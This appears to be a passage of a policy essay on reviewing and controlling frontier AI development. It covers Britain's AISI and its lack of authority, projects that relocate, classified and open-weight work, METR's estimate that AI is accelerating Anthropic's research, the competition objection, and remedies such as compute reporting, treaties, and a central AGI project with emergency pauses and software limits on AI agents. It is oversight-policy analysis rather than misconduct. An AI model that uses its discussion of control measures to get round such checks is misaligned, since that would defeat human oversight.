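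Britain has plenty of expertise in testing AI but little authority to use it. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons, AISI is not a regulator and the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI. Companies don't have to give AISI access to a model before release, report incidents to it, or act when it thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

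A British law would close only part of this gap, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. It could cover Google DeepMind's work in London, but not Google's work in California. A better board at one company can't close the gap either, since it has authority over only that company's staff. Countries that buy models can set conditions on their sale, as the EU does, but those conditions may never apply to a model a company keeps for its own research.

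### Projects that move country

Nobody seems to have counted the AI projects that moved to avoid a review. Few projects have had much reason to move, because few face a review, but many could do it easily. Twenty of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey were already multinational, so they could shift work between offices without anyone resigning.

In 2001, while the US government was deciding how far to restrict funding for embryonic stem cell research, the biologist Roger Pedersen left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge, because the British government was more supportive. AI companies can move faster than biologists because they have no laboratory to rebuild. The Chinese start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, reportedly because of American limits on investment rather than any ethics committee.

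A board can close some of this gap itself. An employer can apply its rules to all its staff wherever they work, so a company with offices in London and Beijing could send both offices' projects to the same committee. Researchers who resign and start again abroad are no longer bound by those rules, and only similar laws in both countries would cover them.

### Classified work

The 2020 survey relied on public sources, so it would have missed a secret government project. The known military contracts are fairly small. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The maximum total of $800 million would pay for about six days of OpenAI's computing in 2026, which suggests that the department was mainly adapting the companies' models.

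A project on the scale of a frontier developer would be hard to keep secret. The smallest of the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks used the equivalent of 620,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. Even with efficient new chips, that much computing power would need roughly half a gigawatt of electricity, the output of a medium-sized power station. But a classified team that started from a company's finished model would need far less computing power.

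Laws on AI often leave this work out. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But secret research can still be reviewed. In 1997 President Clinton told federal agencies that did classified research on people to include a non-government member with a security clearance on the review board, and to let any member who objected appeal to the head of the agency. An AI board could work the same way if a law or presidential order required it, though the public couldn't tell whether it was a good board.

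### Small groups and open models

The legal scholar McGinnis observed in 2010 that people could do AGI research in a garage, whereas nuclear weapons need a large infrastructure. According to Kaj_Sotala and colleagues, Scherer replied in 2015 that governments and big companies were becoming so prominent in the field that regulation could work. Both were partly right, since only a very large company can train a frontier model, but people can modify an open-weight one for a few hundred dollars.

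Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had built more than 100,000 models from its Qwen series. If sorting each model took a 15-minute form, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about a year for 15 people. If one in 1,000 then needed a 30-hour review, that would add 3,000 hours. A national office could manage this. Finding the developers would be harder, because many have no host institution and never publish anything.

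A university board can oversee its own staff and students. For everyone else, the last good opportunity for review comes before the original developer publishes the model's parameters. The developer's board could ask what the model would be able to do without its safeguards, since somebody will remove them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the protections Britain lacks, and notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish open-weight models. A British rule couldn't stop those developers from publishing, and no country can recall the files once they are public.

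### Research by AI agents

Sotala and Yampolskiy warned in 2015 that an AI might become able to improve its own software faster and faster. Nobody has shown that this is happening without people, but AI now does enough of the work at one company to affect the pace of improvement.

METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'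 models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may be correct, but a review board would want to see the 1.97 figure because a doubling in the speed of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy.

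The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions mainly because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its previous rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave such a speed-up by November a chance of under 4%. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

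Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress. They also say that they published quickly, may have made modelling errors and haven't established why their earlier model was wrong. Their forecast is a good reason to prepare for 2027, but a weak basis for planning around a particular month.

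A review takes the same number of days however fast the research goes, so more happens while the board is deciding. Multiplying the length of a review by METR's 1.9 gives the amount of progress, measured at the old pace, that Anthropic would make in that time:

| Review | Length | Progress in that time, in days at the old pace | Range (1.5 to 2.8 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ethics panel, at its slowest | 14 days | 27 | 21–39 |
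| A Chinese ethics committee's normal limit | 30 days | 57 | 45–84 |
| METR's stay at Anthropic | 78 days | 148 | 117–218 |
| Median European approval in the brain-injury study | 114 days | 217 | 171–319 |
| A yearly recheck | 365 days | 694 | 548–1,022 |

A committee that takes two weeks to decide could keep up with this pace, but a yearly recheck would be too late by what used to be nearly two years of progress. Reviewing experiments individually would be harder. If an AI agent finishes one every two hours, it can complete 360 in the 30 days that a Chinese committee has for one decision.

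A better board can deal with part of this by approving limits on the agent instead of individual experiments. It would set the agent's computing budget and permissions in advance, have software stop any run that exceeded them, and keep a reviewer on call. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests an emergency channel like CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A board would still need someone who could decide that quickly.

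Limits set in advance work less well as AI replaces people in the research. Boards learn about trouble largely from researchers who notice something odd and mention it, and a company that had replaced its researchers with AI would have few such people left. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter in which AISI told the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though AISI was highly uncertain about this. A board could cap how much research AI may do without people, but its company would then be slower than any rival without a cap, so this probably needs a rule that covers rivals too.

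### The competition objection

If a board holds back careful researchers, careless ones may get ahead. This is the main argument against review, and it affects governments as well as companies. In a House of Lords debate, one speaker said that the US fears falling behind China, while Britain fears impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The strength of the objection depends partly on the length of the delay. In early 2026, the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of that lead, and a 114-day review nearly all of it. The leading companies are much closer to each other, so even a 30-day delay could change their order. A company would lose less time if the review ran alongside testing it would do anyway.

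The harm from the careful developer losing its lead also depends on how it would have used that lead. Everyone loses if it would have spent those months making its models safer, but the public loses much less if it would have spent them training the next model. Some harms don't depend on who is ahead. The July attack harmed Hugging Face, even if a more careless company might have done the same.

McGinnis responded to the race by proposing that the government leave AGI development unregulated and pay for projects that aim to build safe AGI. In a related 2015 proposal, Kaushal and Nolan argued that any project willing to skirt regulations would move faster, and that governments should fund projects that meet particular criteria, possibly as an "AI Manhattan Project".

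Funding safe projects requires no inspectors or treaty, and researchers apply for it willingly. But careless projects can carry on, so funding only improves a safe project's chances of reaching AGI first. The funding would also have to be enormous. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber-defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). That sum would pay for less than a week of OpenAI's computing.

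The plan doesn't avoid review either, because somebody has to decide which projects are safe enough to fund. A panel that reads proposals and can withhold money is already close to Stanford's, so McGinnis's idea works better as an addition to review than as a substitute. Funding is especially useful for safety research that companies have little commercial reason to do.

### Replies to the objection

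If every competitor faces the same review, none gains by being careless. That depends heavily on enforcement, because a company that obeys falls behind one that secretly doesn't. The regulator needs to be able to detect unreported training and impose a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low. National rules also don't cover foreign competitors.

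A board that reviews only the highest-risk projects slows very little research, so a careless rival gains less from the delay. It needs fewer inspectors, but someone still has to check that the exempt projects qualify for the exemption. This approach doesn't help much with the leading companies, because the projects they are racing to finish would still need review.

**International agreement.** A treaty could bind the foreign competitors as well. Kaj_Sotala and colleagues cite Shulman and Armstrong, who suggest that AGI might be so destabilising that leaders would cooperate more than usual, and Gubrud, who worries that it could make countries more self-reliant and less willing to cooperate. Verification is the hard part, because inspectors can find a large data centre but can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

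A treaty may also come too late. Goertzel and Pitt predicted in 2012 that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that made it obvious AGI was possible, and that AGI might then arrive before the negotiations ended. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, the same year in which Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher.

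### Remedies above the single institution

Four remedies would put the authority somewhere other than the host institution:

| Remedy | What it could reach | What it would miss | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national body with stop power | Companies with no duty to submit, including their internal work | Developers abroad | A right to enter, test and halt |
| Reports from computer suppliers | Large projects that nobody has declared | Cheap modifications of open models | Knowing who the customer really is |
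| An international body | Projects that move, and foreign rivals | Countries that stay out | Inspections that states will accept |
| One central AGI project | Domestic rivals and classified work | Foreign projects and models already released | A government that obeys its own board |

A national body would be the most direct successor to Posner's proposed federal board. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements, which double as a list of what such a body would need:

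- To find out what is happening, it would need a legal right of access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- To act on what it found, it would need enforceable controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, the power to restrict or halt deployment, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.
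- Britain also lacks agreed definitions of unacceptable harm, and adequate rules on liability and redress.

These powers depend on one another. A regulator that could halt a model but had no right to examine it would have to rely on the company's account. AISI, by contrast, often sees the models but can't stop them. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and it thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable.

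Burnham has accepted some of this in principle. On 30 November 2026 he called for human control of AI, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, and said that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also promised that day to pass a bill, but it deals with cybersecurity and wouldn't let anyone halt a frontier model. The bill would bring data centres under regulation, so a later law could build on it to require reports about the training done there.

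The US government has partly tried supplier reporting. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of certain safety tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it never required specific tests. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies also report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Biden administration never finalised that rule, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

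A rule could require cloud companies to report any customer whose use could add up to 10^25 operations in 90 days. That many operations would take about 7 million hours on H100 chips running at 40% of full speed, so the rule would apply to anyone renting more than about 3,250 of them for the whole period. This would cost around $17.5 million, and few customers spend that much without the supplier noticing. But a developer could split its experiments among four suppliers and stay below the limit at each, unless one office added up the reports. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division mostly supply their own computing, so they would in effect be reporting on themselves. The rule would never cover a project as small as Stanford's s1.

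An international body could combine such reports from different countries. Wilson's treaty would give it inspectors and the power to require a ban. Burnham's plan is much more modest so far. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain is offering other countries the institute's help with testing. The science may not support anything stronger yet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI sees "significant limitations" in today's methods for making AI safe, and says nobody can reliably show that these methods would hold up on more powerful systems. Inspectors could still verify simpler things, such as how much computing power a developer used and whether it had reported its accidents.

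The most drastic remedy is a single AGI project under the US government. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this would be wise, but proposes ways to make it safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse major decisions, especially training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. The project would have to make a positive case for safety before moving to each new stage. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint.

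Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing. For their own tests, OpenAI's framework once used a factor of two, Anthropic's used four and Google DeepMind's used six. A smaller factor would give the board more chances to stop the work. If the next model had 100 times the effective compute of the last, a factor of two would produce six reports along the way, a factor of four would produce three, and a factor of six would produce two.

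This board would be stronger than any now operating at an AI company, and no domestic competitor could overtake the project while it deliberated. But the government would be employer, funder and reviewer at once, which is the conflict of interest that makes company boards hard to trust. It would probably also have started the project to win a race. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders to be ready to give up that race if the evidence shows they can't win it safely, but a board would struggle to make them do so. Pooling the computing power of the five largest American developers would give the project about 3.5 times the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so AGI might arrive sooner.
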